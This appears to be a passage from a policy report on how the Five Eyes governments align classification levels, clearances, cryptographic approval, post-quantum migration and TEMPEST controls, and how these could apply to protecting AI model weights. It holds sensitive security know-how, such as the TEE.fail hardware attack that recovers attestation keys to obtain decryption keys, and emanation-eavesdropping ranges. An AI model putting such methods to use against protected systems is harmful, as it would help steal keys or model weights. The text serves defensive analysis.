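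Other side effects seem likely, though the guidance does not list them. Fewer people in London can read the paper than its author probably expected. A British analyst who quotes it in a new report has reason to mark the report UK SECRET, and when the report reaches Washington, American staff will protect the same facts as SECRET, one level higher than in the original paper. The guidance allows a dual marking when British staff add classified material to a foreign document, which would help the next reader see which country assigned each level.

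Australia kept the earlier handling rules for its old CONFIDENTIAL papers. It grades its premises in five security zones, with Zone Five the most secure. Staff may store an old CONFIDENTIAL paper in a strong container in Zone Two, where they may not store SECRET papers. This spares offices the expense of upgrading their archives, but staff have to remember the rules for a level that nobody has been able to assign since the reform.

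### Which clearance, and whose citizen

Britain requires a Security Check for foreign SECRET material, and the same check covers foreign CONFIDENTIAL. Britain's Counter-Terrorist Check covers neither. Australia has four clearance levels. Baseline is enough for PROTECTED, Negative Vetting Level 1 for SECRET, and Negative Vetting Level 2 for TOP SECRET. Positive Vetting, the highest level, is for the most sensitive compartments.

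The home country vets the person, since it can most easily check police files and tax records and interview former neighbors, and then vouches for them to its partners. The most detailed public example is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement for the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024), which the United States, Britain and Australia signed in November 2021 for Australia's nuclear-powered submarines. Before a visit, the sponsoring government had to send a written assurance with the visitor's full name, date and place of birth, citizenship and position. It also had to state the type of clearance and the scope of the investigation behind it, so the host could judge how thoroughly the visitor had been vetted.

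That agreement let each government set its own vetting criteria, but each had to show the other two its criteria and tell them about significant changes. The 1953 rules for signals intelligence did set a minimum. The 2002 treaty between Australia and the United States also includes criteria for granting clearances.

Such notice matters because a check's meaning can change while its name stays the same. The American note of 2011 accepted Britain's Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a set of pre-employment checks, as adequate screening under US arms-export rules. It also recorded an understanding that these checks gave British employees access to British SECRET material. By 2024, British policy required a Security Check for regular or uncontrolled access to SECRET. Both statements can be true if the note covered only occasional, supervised access, but it drew no such distinction. The note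 was also expressly not binding under international law.

Even people with the right clearance can be refused access because of their nationality. British guidance sets no nationality rule for foreign RESTRICTED papers. From CONFIDENTIAL upward, it requires the sender's written approval for most third-country readers, but someone with British and another nationality can normally read the papers without it if there is no actual or potential conflict of loyalty. For TOP SECRET, however, the guidance expects access to be limited to people whose only nationality is that of one of the parties.

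The submarine agreement limited access to citizens of the three countries. Even an Australian employed by the British program could not see American information without further consent.

Governments can also use markings to exclude allies. The Australian caveat AUSTEO, for Australian Eyes Only, restricts a paper to Australian citizens, including dual citizens. AGAO, for Australian Government Access Only, also admits cleared officials from the other Five Eyes governments if they are on exchange, attachment or a long posting in Australia's intelligence community or its defense department. Most other Australian agencies must treat AGAO papers as AUSTEO, so a British exchange officer could lose access to a paper by moving from the defense department to another agency. The American marking NOFORN keeps a document from all foreign governments. Under the Intelligence Community's principles, agencies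 should use it as little as possible and decide case by case.

In notes exchanged with the 2002 treaty, Australia and the United States recorded that each would continue its existing practice for elected federal representatives, so Australian members of parliament could see classified information without a clearance.

### How a company gets cleared

A British site needs a facility security clearance to handle foreign material classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. Britain calls a cleared site List X. If the US Department of Defense wants to send classified drawings to a British manufacturer, it asks the British authorities whether the site has a clearance. If the site has none, the Americans can request one, and Britain will consider starting the process. Britain does not issue companies a certificate they could show to customers.

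Britain won't clear a person or site just because they might need clearance later. A site must have a foreign sponsor and an established need to hold classified material. For a person, the requesting security authority must confirm the need, and individuals can't apply for themselves. The policy presumably saves scarce vetting staff and stops companies from collecting clearances to advertise themselves. It also means that companies, including AI developers, can't prepare for foreign classified work by getting cleared early.

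This favors companies that already have a clearance, since a customer in a hurry has reason to prefer them. The guidance tries to limit this advantage by advising customers not to exclude an uncleared company from bidding if neither the bid nor the work involves classified material on its premises. A company that is excluded anyway can raise the matter with the British authorities. British companies may also bid for classified work from governments that have no security agreement with Britain, but Britain then has no obligation to clear them or their staff. The agreements therefore affect which markets a company can realistically enter.

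Below CONFIDENTIAL, the rules are lighter. Australian suppliers need no facility clearance for UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) also allowed companies in its industry security program to keep such information on their own networks once the networks met its entry-level standards and received accreditation. A few countries do require site clearances at this level, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Release of UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and Equivalent Third Party Classified Material* (2017) tells British contractors how to get confirmation before sending anything there.

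Cleared staff need separate permission to visit partners abroad. A British engineer who wants to discuss CONFIDENTIAL material at an overseas company usually has to submit a request through the British authorities, who pass it to the authority responsible for the site. The guidance advises allowing 20 working days, so the engineer may have to wait about a month even if both sides are cleared.

Clearances are harder to handle when a company is located in one country and owned by shareholders in another. The industrial annex to the 1961 agreement between Britain and the United States covers this case. It normally requires classified material to travel through representatives the two governments have designated. As an exception, the US government may give material directly to a British-owned company in the United States, and Britain may do the same for an American-owned company in Britain. The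 company must have a "reciprocal security clearance", and the government that owns the information must have found it releasable under its disclosure policy.

A company owned, controlled or influenced by a third country is not eligible for classified contracts, although the releasing government may make case-by-case exceptions. The published passages do not exempt the other Five Eyes countries, so as worded, a British manufacturer with a Canadian parent would need an exception to work with American secrets.

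The annex dates from April 18, 1984, according to an agreement on weapons detection in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Co-operation in Research and Development of Weapons Detection and Protection-Related Technologies* (2005). It is therefore too recent to show how Western intelligence agencies used contractors in their early decades, as Privacy International suggests it does, and is better evidence of how the two governments dealt with companies late in the Cold War. Privacy International is right, however, that the annex sets no limit on the type of classified information that contractors may receive.

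### A minimum standard with recognition on top

Of the three ways of harmonizing, matching levels is closest to a common minimum standard. The parties' rules differ, and each may protect the other's papers more strictly than it must, as Britain does with CONFIDENTIAL. But the 1961 agreement ties the minimum to the sender's rules, and the 2002 treaty ties it to how the recipient treats its own papers. Under the 2002 treaty, a country that relaxed its protection of its own SECRET papers could do the same with its partner's. The partner would learn of any relevant change in the law but could not veto it.

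Governments recognize each other's clearances, within limits. A government that accepts another's clearance still decides for itself whether to grant access, and it can count nationality, ownership or the lack of a need to know against a cleared applicant.

The submarine agreement set a firmer minimum than either of the older agreements. Each of the three governments had to keep standards at least as strict as those in its annexes, which covered personnel, buildings and documents. Their security staff could visit one another to judge whether the three systems were adequate and reasonably comparable. The agreement was set to expire no later than the end of 2025, but recipients must protect the information for as long as they hold it. It concerned one narrow and exceptionally sensitive technology, so a written minimum and visits by foreign inspectors were probably easier to justify than they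 would be for everyday defense papers.

The five countries form ten pairs, and each pair can agree on which of their levels match. Britain could therefore drop CONFIDENTIAL in 2014 without the consent of its four allies. But an official who handles papers from all four has to know which agreement applies to each paper.

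## Approving and sharing cryptography

Two governments can exchange a document even if they label it slightly differently. Encrypted communication requires the devices at both ends to use the same algorithm, message format and key, or the recipient can't read the message. Each government also has to trust a device kept in another country by people it does not employ.

The United States and Britain ran into this problem in the Second World War. American forces used a rotor machine, the ECM Mark II, and would not show its design to the British, who had their own machine, Typex. Engineers built adapters that made both machines behave like a common third design, the Combined Cipher Machine, which the allies began using in 1943. Each country kept its own machine for national traffic, so an enemy who solved the common cipher would have read joint messages but not purely American or British ones.

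Military staffs also needed common operating procedures, which a wartime board set. Its successor, the Combined Communications-Electronics Board (CCEB), brings together military communications staffs from all five countries. It issues the Allied Communications Publications, which cover topics including message formats, radio procedure and short operating signals, so an operator in Wellington can correctly route a message from Ottawa. Each country's own cryptographic authority still approves the cipher device.

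### From algorithm to lost key

Before Australia and the United Kingdom can exchange SECRET reports over a link between Canberra and London, the two governments have to accept the same cryptographic algorithms. Most modern links combine two kinds. Symmetric encryption scrambles the message with a secret key that both ends hold. Public-key methods let two devices that have never shared a secret agree on such a key and check each other's identity through digital signatures.

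The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for cryptography* (2026) allow agencies to use only one general-purpose symmetric algorithm, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The minimum strength is 112 bits for material up to PROTECTED, 128 bits for SECRET and 192 bits for TOP SECRET. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs, so the TOP SECRET minimum requires 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) times as many guesses as the SECRET minimum. For SECRET and TOP SECRET material, the directorate also allows high-assurance algorithms, which the guidelines do not describe.

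Even when an algorithm is good, small flaws in the device that runs it can be disastrous and hard to find. Australian agencies must therefore use High Assurance Cryptographic Equipment to send SECRET and TOP SECRET data over insecure networks. The directorate approves each type of device and writes its operating instructions. For OFFICIAL: Sensitive and PROTECTED data, agencies can use commercial products that have passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. The next best evidence is a certificate from the testing program that NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run together. Australia thus relies on its allies' laboratories only for data classified below SECRET.

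Britain also recognizes some foreign approvals. For foreign material up to CONFIDENTIAL, approval by either the NCSC or the partner government is enough. For foreign SECRET and TOP SECRET material, the UK government requires NCSC approval for any cryptographic product on a trusted network, but on a public network it accepts a product "normally approved by NCSC or the foreign government". Oddly, the stricter rule applies to the safer network, perhaps because Britain runs the trusted network itself, while a link across a public one needs a product that both governments can use.

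In the United States, the NSA certifies all high-assurance devices. According to the *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the NSA also takes on the risk of using them, as long as users follow its operating doctrine. An approval therefore covers both the device and how it is used, which is one reason allies need common operating instructions.

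The approved devices also have to work with each other. Two encryptors could both use AES and still fail to connect because they package the data or negotiate keys differently. For network traffic, the NSA developed the High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE) specification, an adaptation of the IPsec standard that companies use for private networks. A HAIPE device at the edge of one site encrypts each packet, and a compatible device at the other site decrypts it. The Secure Communications Interoperability Protocol (SCIP) is for secure calls and data sessions. The two terminals agree on their settings and encrypt from end to end, so the call can cross telephone, radio and satellite networks that play no part in the encryption. Both protocols let governments buy from different manufacturers, as long as the products share algorithms and keys.

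All American end cryptographic units, the devices that encrypt and decrypt data, depend on a separate system for their keys, the NSA's Key Management Infrastructure. An ally that uses such a unit to talk to American forces presumably depends on it too, at least for the shared keys. Staff have long loaded keys by hand, often from a portable device plugged into the encryptor. Britain has begun to reduce this work. In October 2025 the NCSC announced that its approval of a first Secure Key Management component had given the country "full over-the-network keying capability", The Stack reported. Network delivery saves courier trips and lets staff replace a lost key faster, but it makes the delivery system a more attractive target.

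The rules for handling an encryptor depend on whether it holds a key and how that key is classified. The United States treats an encryptor without a key as unclassified but still tracks it as a "controlled cryptographic item". Once Australian staff load a key, they must transport the device at the key's classification, such as SECRET for a SECRET key. The device must also not leak its key through stray electromagnetic signals.

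A stolen key may expose both past and future messages. Australian staff must report a suspected compromise to their organization's chief information security officer as soon as possible and change the keys. To limit the damage in advance, the directorate requires IPsec links to use a fresh key agreement for each session and to end each session within four hours. The fresh key agreement prevents a thief who gets one session's key from opening the others.

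Both ends of the Canberra–London link must change a shared key together, so London needs to hear quickly about a loss in Canberra. Australia's public guidelines cover only reporting within the organization, but the directorate's separate instructions for high-assurance equipment take precedence and may well cover notifying allies. In Britain, organizations must report a suspected compromise of foreign classified information to the Cabinet Office. Reporting rules don't help if a thief copies the key unnoticed, which is a good reason to change keys on a schedule.

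### What the United States will release

Many allied communications links depend on American equipment, so American export decisions affect how the other four governments communicate. NTISS's *Release of Communications Security Equipment, Material, or Information to Foreign Enterprises*, a memorandum on foreign-owned companies, mentions a separate national policy of January 16, 1981 on release to foreign governments. That policy's modern successor is CNSSP-8, issued by the Committee on National Security Systems. CNSSP-8 is not public, but the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (C4ISR) and Communications Security* (2021) describes how it fits with the rules for other countries.

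| Buyer | Release rules | Owner after a government sale | Direct purchase from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | CNSSP-8 and allied agreements | The buyer | Allowed for products the NSA selects |
| Other NATO members | CNSSP-8 and allied agreements | The buyer | No general provision |
| Other countries | CJCSI 6510.06, an instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The United States | No general provision |

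Under CJCSI 6510.06, a regional American military command first has to show that it needs secure communications with a foreign country. The country's wish to communicate with American forces is not sufficient justification, even if the country is buying American weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems can then grant a release in principle, which lets officials discuss equipment in detail but not hand any over. A release in specific normally covers named products in a stated quantity. The country also has to sign a security agreement before it receives anything.

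The Five Eyes partners avoid most of these steps, but they are not entitled to whatever they request. The committee and the NSA approve a transfer only when it has a clearly defined benefit to American foreign policy, military, intelligence or economic objectives. The NSA also chooses which products manufacturers may sell directly to the four partners. Even some equipment with lighter controls needs approval. An older CNSS instruction let foreign governments buy a class of products for SECRET and below only after the national release procedure.

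An ally such as Australia can therefore own an American encryptor and still need the United States for shared keys, repairs and new algorithms.

### Keeping pace with American equipment: the Canadian case

When the United States retires an algorithm, its partners have to replace or upgrade their devices or lose their secure link with it. For example, the Canadian Department of National Defence's *Defence Cryptographic Modernization Project (DCPM)* page describes an umbrella project to replace "Type 1" units, the American term for devices certified for classified information. The department started the project as a result of a similar program in the United States. Its *Advanced Cryptographic Capabilities Project Increment 1* page describes another project, which upgrades high-assurance units in step with the second wave of Canadian and American modernization.

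The largest of these projects replaces secure radios for the army, navy, air force and special forces. The Department of National Defence's *Defence CMP Secure Radio Sub-Project* page lists better interoperability with allies as a benefit. The dates and budgets (in Canadian dollars) below are from the department's *Projects by Defence Capability Investment Area*.

| Project | Budget range | First delivery planned | Final delivery planned |
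|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Cryptographic Capabilities, Increment 1 | $20–49 million | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
| Classified Security Management Infrastructure | $20–49 million | 2024/25 | 2026/27 |
| Secure Radio | $250–499 million | – | 2025/26 |

The three projects total between $290 million and $597 million. The umbrella project may add to this. The department's list gives its budget as under $20 million, but the project's own page gives $25 million to $49 million. The dates are plans, and the list appears to be several years old, so Canada may have delivered some of the equipment later than shown.

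These figures omit some costs. The department classes 25 projects as encryption projects, including new warships, fighter aircraft and satellites, because they all need secure communications. Replacing a radio in a warship also requires a maintenance slot, new cables and trained staff. According to a parliamentary record on openparliament.ca, CSE's part of the federal budget has also included a multi-year proposal to modernize aging cryptographic equipment, partly to protect classified information in military systems.

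The same cycle has been expensive elsewhere. New Zealand's 2016 budget set aside NZ$120.2 million over four years to upgrade the country's high-grade cryptographic infrastructure, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC). Australia's program, JP 2069, began as a two-phase project in a plan for 2004 to 2014 and grew to four phases. The Australian Defence Magazine's *The quest for high grade cryptographic equipment* (2013) reported that the equipment would begin operating in late 2014. Australia's Department of Defence now has another project to update radios and encryptors before their algorithms become obsolete, partly to stay connected with partners.

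### The move to post-quantum cryptography

The next replacement is larger because it affects nearly every system that uses public-key cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods now in common use. Nobody has built one, but an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one exists. AES is much less vulnerable, especially with long keys.

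NIST has published replacement algorithms that should resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two devices establish a shared key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Each has several parameter sets, and the larger ones offer more security but need more data. The table compares published guidance, which mostly concerns commercial equipment because the governments do not publish the algorithms in some of their high-assurance devices.

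| Country | Timetable | Parameter sets |
|---|---|---|
| United States, national security systems | New purchases resistant from 2027; all equipment capable by 2030; all systems resistant by 2031 | ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 |
| United Kingdom | Inventory and plan by 2028; priority systems by 2031; all systems by 2035 | ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 recommended for most uses |
| Canada, unclassified government systems | Initial plans by April 2026; priority systems by end of 2031; the rest by end of 2035 | Separate list for material up to PROTECTED B |
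| Australia | Older public-key methods not approved beyond 2030 | ML-KEM-768 or 1024 and ML-DSA-65 or 87; only the larger sets after 2030 |
| New Zealand | Inventory and planning; no completion date | None approved in November 2025; additions in preparation in May 2026 |

The American dates are the defaults that Stern presented for the NSA in March 2026 in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (2026), and some product lines may get their own dates. The NSA (2024) requires the same ML-KEM parameter set and 256-bit AES keys at every classification level. The British row follows the NCSC's timetable of March 2025, and the Canadian dates follow a roadmap that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published in June 2025. The centre's *Cryptographic algorithms for UNCLASSIFIED, PROTECTED A, and PROTECTED B information* (2025) does not cover SECRET information, so it does not specify what a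 classified Canadian link will use.

In 2022, the United States aimed to stop using vulnerable cryptography by 2035. President Trump signed an order on June 22, 2026 to speed up its migration to post-quantum cryptography. Two days later, the White House budget director instructed agencies to carry out the order (Vought 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Agencies have to move their most critical systems by the end of 2030, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a law firm's summary. They also had to submit migration plans by October 22, 2026.

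Vought's instructions do not cover national security systems, which include most military and intelligence networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) notes that a separate presidential memorandum that month dealt with the cybersecurity of those systems. The Department of War had already required in April that its systems support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 and use it by the end of 2031, unless the department makes an exception.

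New Zealand's published guidance is the least advanced of the five. The GCSB's *Preparation for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) told agencies to list their vulnerable systems and decide which to move first, but approved no post-quantum algorithm. B2B News (2026) reported that by May 2026 the country's cybersecurity center was adding post-quantum algorithms from international standards bodies. New Zealand agencies will therefore probably use the same NIST algorithms as the other four states, but nobody outside government can yet tell which parameter sizes they will have to use or which deadlines they will have to meet.

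These differences do not prevent the five governments from communicating today, because a device can support several parameter sets and two devices can use any set that both accept. Australia says it prefers certain key sizes for compatibility with the NSA's suite, and from 2031 its choices for key establishment and signatures match the American ones. A British product that supports both ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 can connect to an American system that follows the NSA's rules, but one that supports only ML-KEM-768 cannot.

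Smaller differences between national rules can also cause problems. Australia lets agencies use a variant of ML-DSA-87 that hashes a large message before signing it, when the normal version is too slow. The NSA's suite excludes that variant, so an American device that follows the suite would reject the signature. Australia also permits, but does not recommend, hybrid schemes that combine an old algorithm with a new one, and both ends need to support the same combination. The US Department of War has ruled out quantum key distribution, which uses quantum properties of light to send keys, so an ally could not rely on it for a link with American forces.

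Delays in moving digital identities to post-quantum cryptography could be more serious than any of these mismatches. Encryption improves gradually as devices move. If 99% of devices have moved, about 98% of the links between devices are safe from quantum attack, since both ends of a link must have moved (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). But Stern notes that if a network accepts even one vulnerable identity, an attacker with a quantum computer can use it to impersonate other devices. On a shared network, an ally that kept its old credentials until 2035 could endanger partners that finished in 2031. The Americans would then have to cut off those credentials, confine the ally to a separate part of the network or accept the risk.

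### Encrypting model weights

Encryption protects a weights file well in storage or in transit to an ally. A developer could send the encrypted file over an ordinary connection and deliver the key separately, as governments do with sensitive messages. A 256-bit AES key is only 32 bytes long, while the weights of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example take up two terabytes. The developer can therefore concentrate its strictest controls on the key, which is small enough to fit in a tamper-resistant device.

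Governments would probably still want to guard the encrypted copy. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that encryption does not lower the classification of data and only reduces the immediate consequences if someone obtains it. Changing a lost key also protects a stored file less than it protects a communications link. If a thief has already copied the encrypted weights, the old key will still open that copy, however quickly the developer re-encrypts its own.

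Quantum computers threaten the secrecy of model weights less than that of diplomatic reports. A report may need to stay secret for decades, but a frontier model usually loses much of its value within a few years. By the time an attacker can decrypt a transfer recorded today, the weights may have little value. Forged signatures are a greater concern for the developer, because an attacker who can forge one might install software on the servers that hold a current model.

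Protecting the model while it is in use is harder, because the processors normally need the decrypted weights to run it. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for a frontier model in ordinary use. Under the Australian rules, staff must treat an encrypted disk at its original classification while it is unlocked. A server that answers requests around the clock stays unlocked for weeks or months. If an ally classified the weights as SECRET, it would therefore have to protect the running machines as SECRET, however good the disk encryption.

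### Running an ally's copy in protected hardware

Hardware-protected computation, or confidential computing, narrows the place where the decrypted weights are available. The processor sets aside a protected area that the operating system and the machine's administrators cannot normally read. Suppose an American developer wants to let the Australian government run a model in a data center in Canberra:

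1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to Canberra, but keeps the key on its own server.
2. The machine in Canberra loads the software that will run the model, and the processor computes a short fingerprint of it.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a private key that belongs to the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The developer's server checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with the software it has approved. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.
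5. The processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts to answer requests.

The arrangement can also protect the ally. If Australian officials encrypt their questions and send them directly to the protected area, the developer does not have to see them.

The holder of the key decides which machines may run the model and with what software. The approved software can keep logs, limit the number of users and block export of the weights. If the developer stops releasing keys, the Canberra machine cannot load the model again after a restart. The developer could cut off access sooner by requiring the software to request renewed permission every few hours and erase the weights if it receives none. Australia would then own the machines and store the file but depend on an American company every day, much as the owner of an American encryptor depends on someone else for its keys.

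This control ends if someone extracts the decrypted weights, because the stolen copy needs no key. The arrangement also cannot prevent people from misusing the model's answers, for example by training another model on them.

The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, which is a problem if the machine is in another country. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack on protected areas in recent Intel and AMD processors. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 to build between the processor and its memory, watched the encrypted traffic and recovered keys used for attestation. With an attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected and trick the developer into sending the decryption key. The attacker needs physical access and control of the machine's software, and a host government or a well-placed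 spy in the data center could have both.

Protected hardware supplements guards and locked rooms, but the developer must still trust the host to some extent. It also adds the manufacturer to the approval chain, because the developer relies on the manufacturer's keys and records to tell a real chip from an imitation. Australia's rules require high-assurance equipment for SECRET data on disks and insecure networks. A commercial processor with a protected area does not qualify merely because it uses AES.

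Specialists want to improve this technology. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module built specifically to hold weights ranked eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. They disclose this conflict of interest, and neither hardware priority is among the recommendations they identify as directly favoring the company's business. The tamper-proof module would resemble a government encryptor more closely than today's commercial processors do, because it would be a sealed device, built for one job, that an approval authority could test before an ally received it.

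## Limiting signals that leak from equipment

A cipher machine with a strong algorithm and a well-guarded key can still leak its messages through stray signals, which TEMPEST measures are meant to limit. When a switch closes or the voltage on a wire changes, the changing current produces an electromagnetic field that spreads like a weak radio broadcast. The field's timing or strength may depend on the data. Nearby wires and pipes can also pick up the signal and carry it out of the building.

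NSA's declassified history *TEMPEST*, which Schneier (2009) dates to 1972 in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, reports that leaked signals can travel half a mile or more through the air and a mile or more along conductors. Cipher machines were the greatest worry because their signals might reveal the daily key settings as well as individual messages. Office equipment also leaks signals, and *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* reports that a modified television set is enough to demonstrate this with a computer screen, though reading text from a modern high-resolution display takes special signal processing.

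### From a wartime laboratory to a shared policy

During the Second World War, a researcher at Bell Laboratories was testing a device that encrypted teletypewriter messages. Each time the device advanced, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and the researcher found that the spikes revealed the message. The US Army's Signal Corps doubted that an enemy could do this in the field, so Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from an army cipher center. They recorded signals for about an hour and had about 75% of the text three or four hours later.

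Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering the lines that ran out of it, and masking its signals with others. Its modified device used shielding and filtering, but the tight shielding trapped heat and made maintenance very difficult. The Signal Corps rejected the device and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter. If the history has the figure right, the zone reached only about 50 feet from its center, less than the distance at which Bell had read the messages.

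The Americans then largely forgot the problem until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same type of device about a quarter of a mile down its signal line. New rules required signals-intelligence sites to control the space for 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or obtain a waiver. According to the NSA history, the 200 feet was arbitrary and was the largest zone that officials thought most stations could maintain.

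A common standard followed a few years later. Boak (1973), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures for NSA staff, describes a 1958 policy of the American armed services. The services aimed not to process classified information on equipment whose signals reached beyond the area they normally controlled, which the policy set at 50 feet. A test document called NAG-1 specified the measurements to take, the sensitivity of the instruments and a series of curves to compare the readings against. If a reading was above the curve, testers could expect an eavesdropper to detect the signal beyond 50 feet.

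Canada and Britain adopted the policy in 1959. This is early evidence of identical rules in the strict sense, with one test method and one numerical limit for three governments. Boak does not say that Australia or New Zealand joined. The policy had no budget, deadline or order of priority, and Boak calls it "toothless".

Tests showed that an eavesdropper could read the Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter, from up to 3,200 feet away. The US Communications Security Board banned existing Flexowriters from classified work overseas. In the United States, it allowed them only for CONFIDENTIAL material inside a 400-foot zone, with exceptions for shielded rooms and operational necessity. Most users could not afford the repairs needed to comply. The CIA stopped using the machines, while most signals-intelligence sites kept theirs under waivers.

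### The NATO levels and their American counterparts

NATO's current test standard is SDIP-27. Its full title includes "TEMPEST Requirements and Evaluation Procedures", according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *TEMPEST standards and guides*. Most details of the tests are secret, as Test & Measurement Tips notes, so what is publicly known about them comes mainly from manufacturers and the trade press.

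| NATO level | American level | NATO zone | Assumed distance to the eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | 0 | About 1 meter, such as a neighboring room |
| B | II | 1 | About 20 meters, or walls that weaken the signal as much |
| C | III | 2 | About 100 meters |

The pairing of levels with zones comes from Interelectronix's *Tempest*. Holland Shielding gives the same pairing and the distances for the first two rows. However, a diagram on Interelectronix's page assigns the three distances to Zones 1, 2 and 3, so the zone numbers are less certain than the levels. The distance for Level C also appears in etm4u's *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*. A companion document, SDIP-28, explains how to divide a site into zones.

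The levels apply to equipment, and the zones apply to places. A Level A computer leaks so little that it can be used next to a wall shared with strangers, while a Level C computer needs about 100 meters of controlled ground or an equivalent barrier.

The American levels come from NSA's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92* (1992), a laboratory standard that was classified CONFIDENTIAL and has since been released in part. Its table of contents, as transcribed on the website Cryptome, lists separate limits for signals that travel through the air and signals that travel along wires. Manufacturers match the American levels to NATO's, which suggests that the tests are similar but does not prove that the secret numerical limits are the same. Australia and New Zealand are not NATO members, so NATO's standard does not bind them.

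### Shielding or distance

In open space, and far enough from the source, the strength of a signal falls in proportion to distance. Engineers express the loss in decibels (dB):

attenuation = 20 × log₁₀(d₂ / d₁)

From 1 meter to 20 meters: 20 × log₁₀(20) ≈ 26 dB

From 1 meter to 100 meters: 20 × log₁₀(100) = 40 dB

A loss of 26 dB leaves one-twentieth of the field strength, and 40 dB leaves one-hundredth. An organization that controls 20 meters around a computer can therefore, in principle, let it leak 26 dB more than if it controlled only 1 meter. If it controls only 1 meter, it can make up the difference with 26 dB of shielding. An army base may already have enough land, but an embassy in a city center usually has to pay for shielding.

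The same formula gives a rough estimate of how strongly the Flexowriter leaked. Boak writes that ordinary teletypewriters were hard to exploit much beyond 200 feet. The Flexowriter's range was 16 times as long, which implies a signal about 24 dB stronger, assuming a similar receiver.

Shielded rooms worked best but were expensive and unpopular. The NSA paid $134,000 for one for its key-production equipment, and the CIA's first model was nicknamed the "Meat Locker". The US Navy had a large one for its computers, but Boak says it left the door open most of the time.

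In real buildings, signals can be weaker or stronger than the formula predicts. A signal at 1 megahertz has a wavelength of 300 meters, so a receiver 20 meters away is still in the near field, where strength usually falls faster than the formula predicts. Concrete and steel weaken the signal further. But a power cable or water pipe can carry it past the boundary with little loss, and a gap around a door can make shielding much less effective. Whether an eavesdropper can use the remaining signal depends on the antenna and on other radio noise.

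Machines that pass their tests separately can still leak signals once someone wires them together. By the early 1960s, American engineers were separating "red" circuits, which carry unencrypted classified information, from "black" ones, which carry encrypted or unclassified signals. They also realized that they had been recommending overlapping measures. A line inside a metal conduit may not need to be far from other lines, and a missile silo needs less protection against radio interception than an office in Germany. In 1965 the NSA began writing guidelines to help sites choose measures that suited their location, equipment and traffic.

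### Certificates and the authorities behind them

The Council of the European Union points out that customers often lack the knowledge or facilities to test a manufacturer's claims, and suggests asking a national TEMPEST authority to confirm officially that a product meets the EU standard. NATO and some national authorities keep records of such confirmations. Britain's national TEMPEST authority is the NCSC.

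In the United States, specialists called Certified TEMPEST Technical Authorities judge what each site needs. A US Defense Department rule, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *TEMPEST Countermeasures*, bases countermeasures on location and classification level, and requires sites outside the continental United States to consider them. ODNI's *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist*, a form for secure intelligence facilities, records the distance to the edge of the space that staff can inspect, and any areas within 100 meters that foreign nationals occupy or foreign companies control, if the facility's staff cannot readily enter them. Waivers seem to have become harder to get. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFI33-203V1*, the national minimum requirements already allow all the risk the government will accept.

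No published agreement appears to oblige the five governments to accept one another's TEMPEST certificates. A shared test method lets an engineer in Ottawa interpret a result from a laboratory in Maryland, but the Canadian authority may still want to repeat the test. Even if all five governments accepted the certificates, these would cover only the product, and the country installing it would still have to check the room, the cables and the neighbors.

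The UK government requires TEMPEST measures for foreign material classified SECRET or above, and for European Space Agency material classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. The British guidance does not specify which equipment level or zone meets this requirement.

### How long it would take to leak a model

Suppose an eavesdropper near an AI data center recovers 1,000 bits a second from stray signals. At this illustrative rate, the time needed to steal data depends heavily on how much the eavesdropper wants.

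| Target | Size | Time at 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | About a quarter of a second |
| Page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 bits | 24 seconds |
| Fine-tuned addition, one-thousandth the size of the model | 16 billion bits | About six months |
| Full weights, 2 terabytes | 16 trillion bits | About 500 years |

Emanations are therefore a much more serious threat to keys, prompts and answers than to a complete set of weights. Someone who steals a key still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, but may be able to get one another way. This is another reason to apply the strictest protection to the devices that hold keys and the screens where staff work.

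The 500-year figure applies only to a single slow leak. A thousand receivers, each recovering a different part of the model at the same rate, would need about six months. But they would have to separate the signals of many processors running at once, which is the difficulty that the ten teletypewriters were supposed to create.

### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

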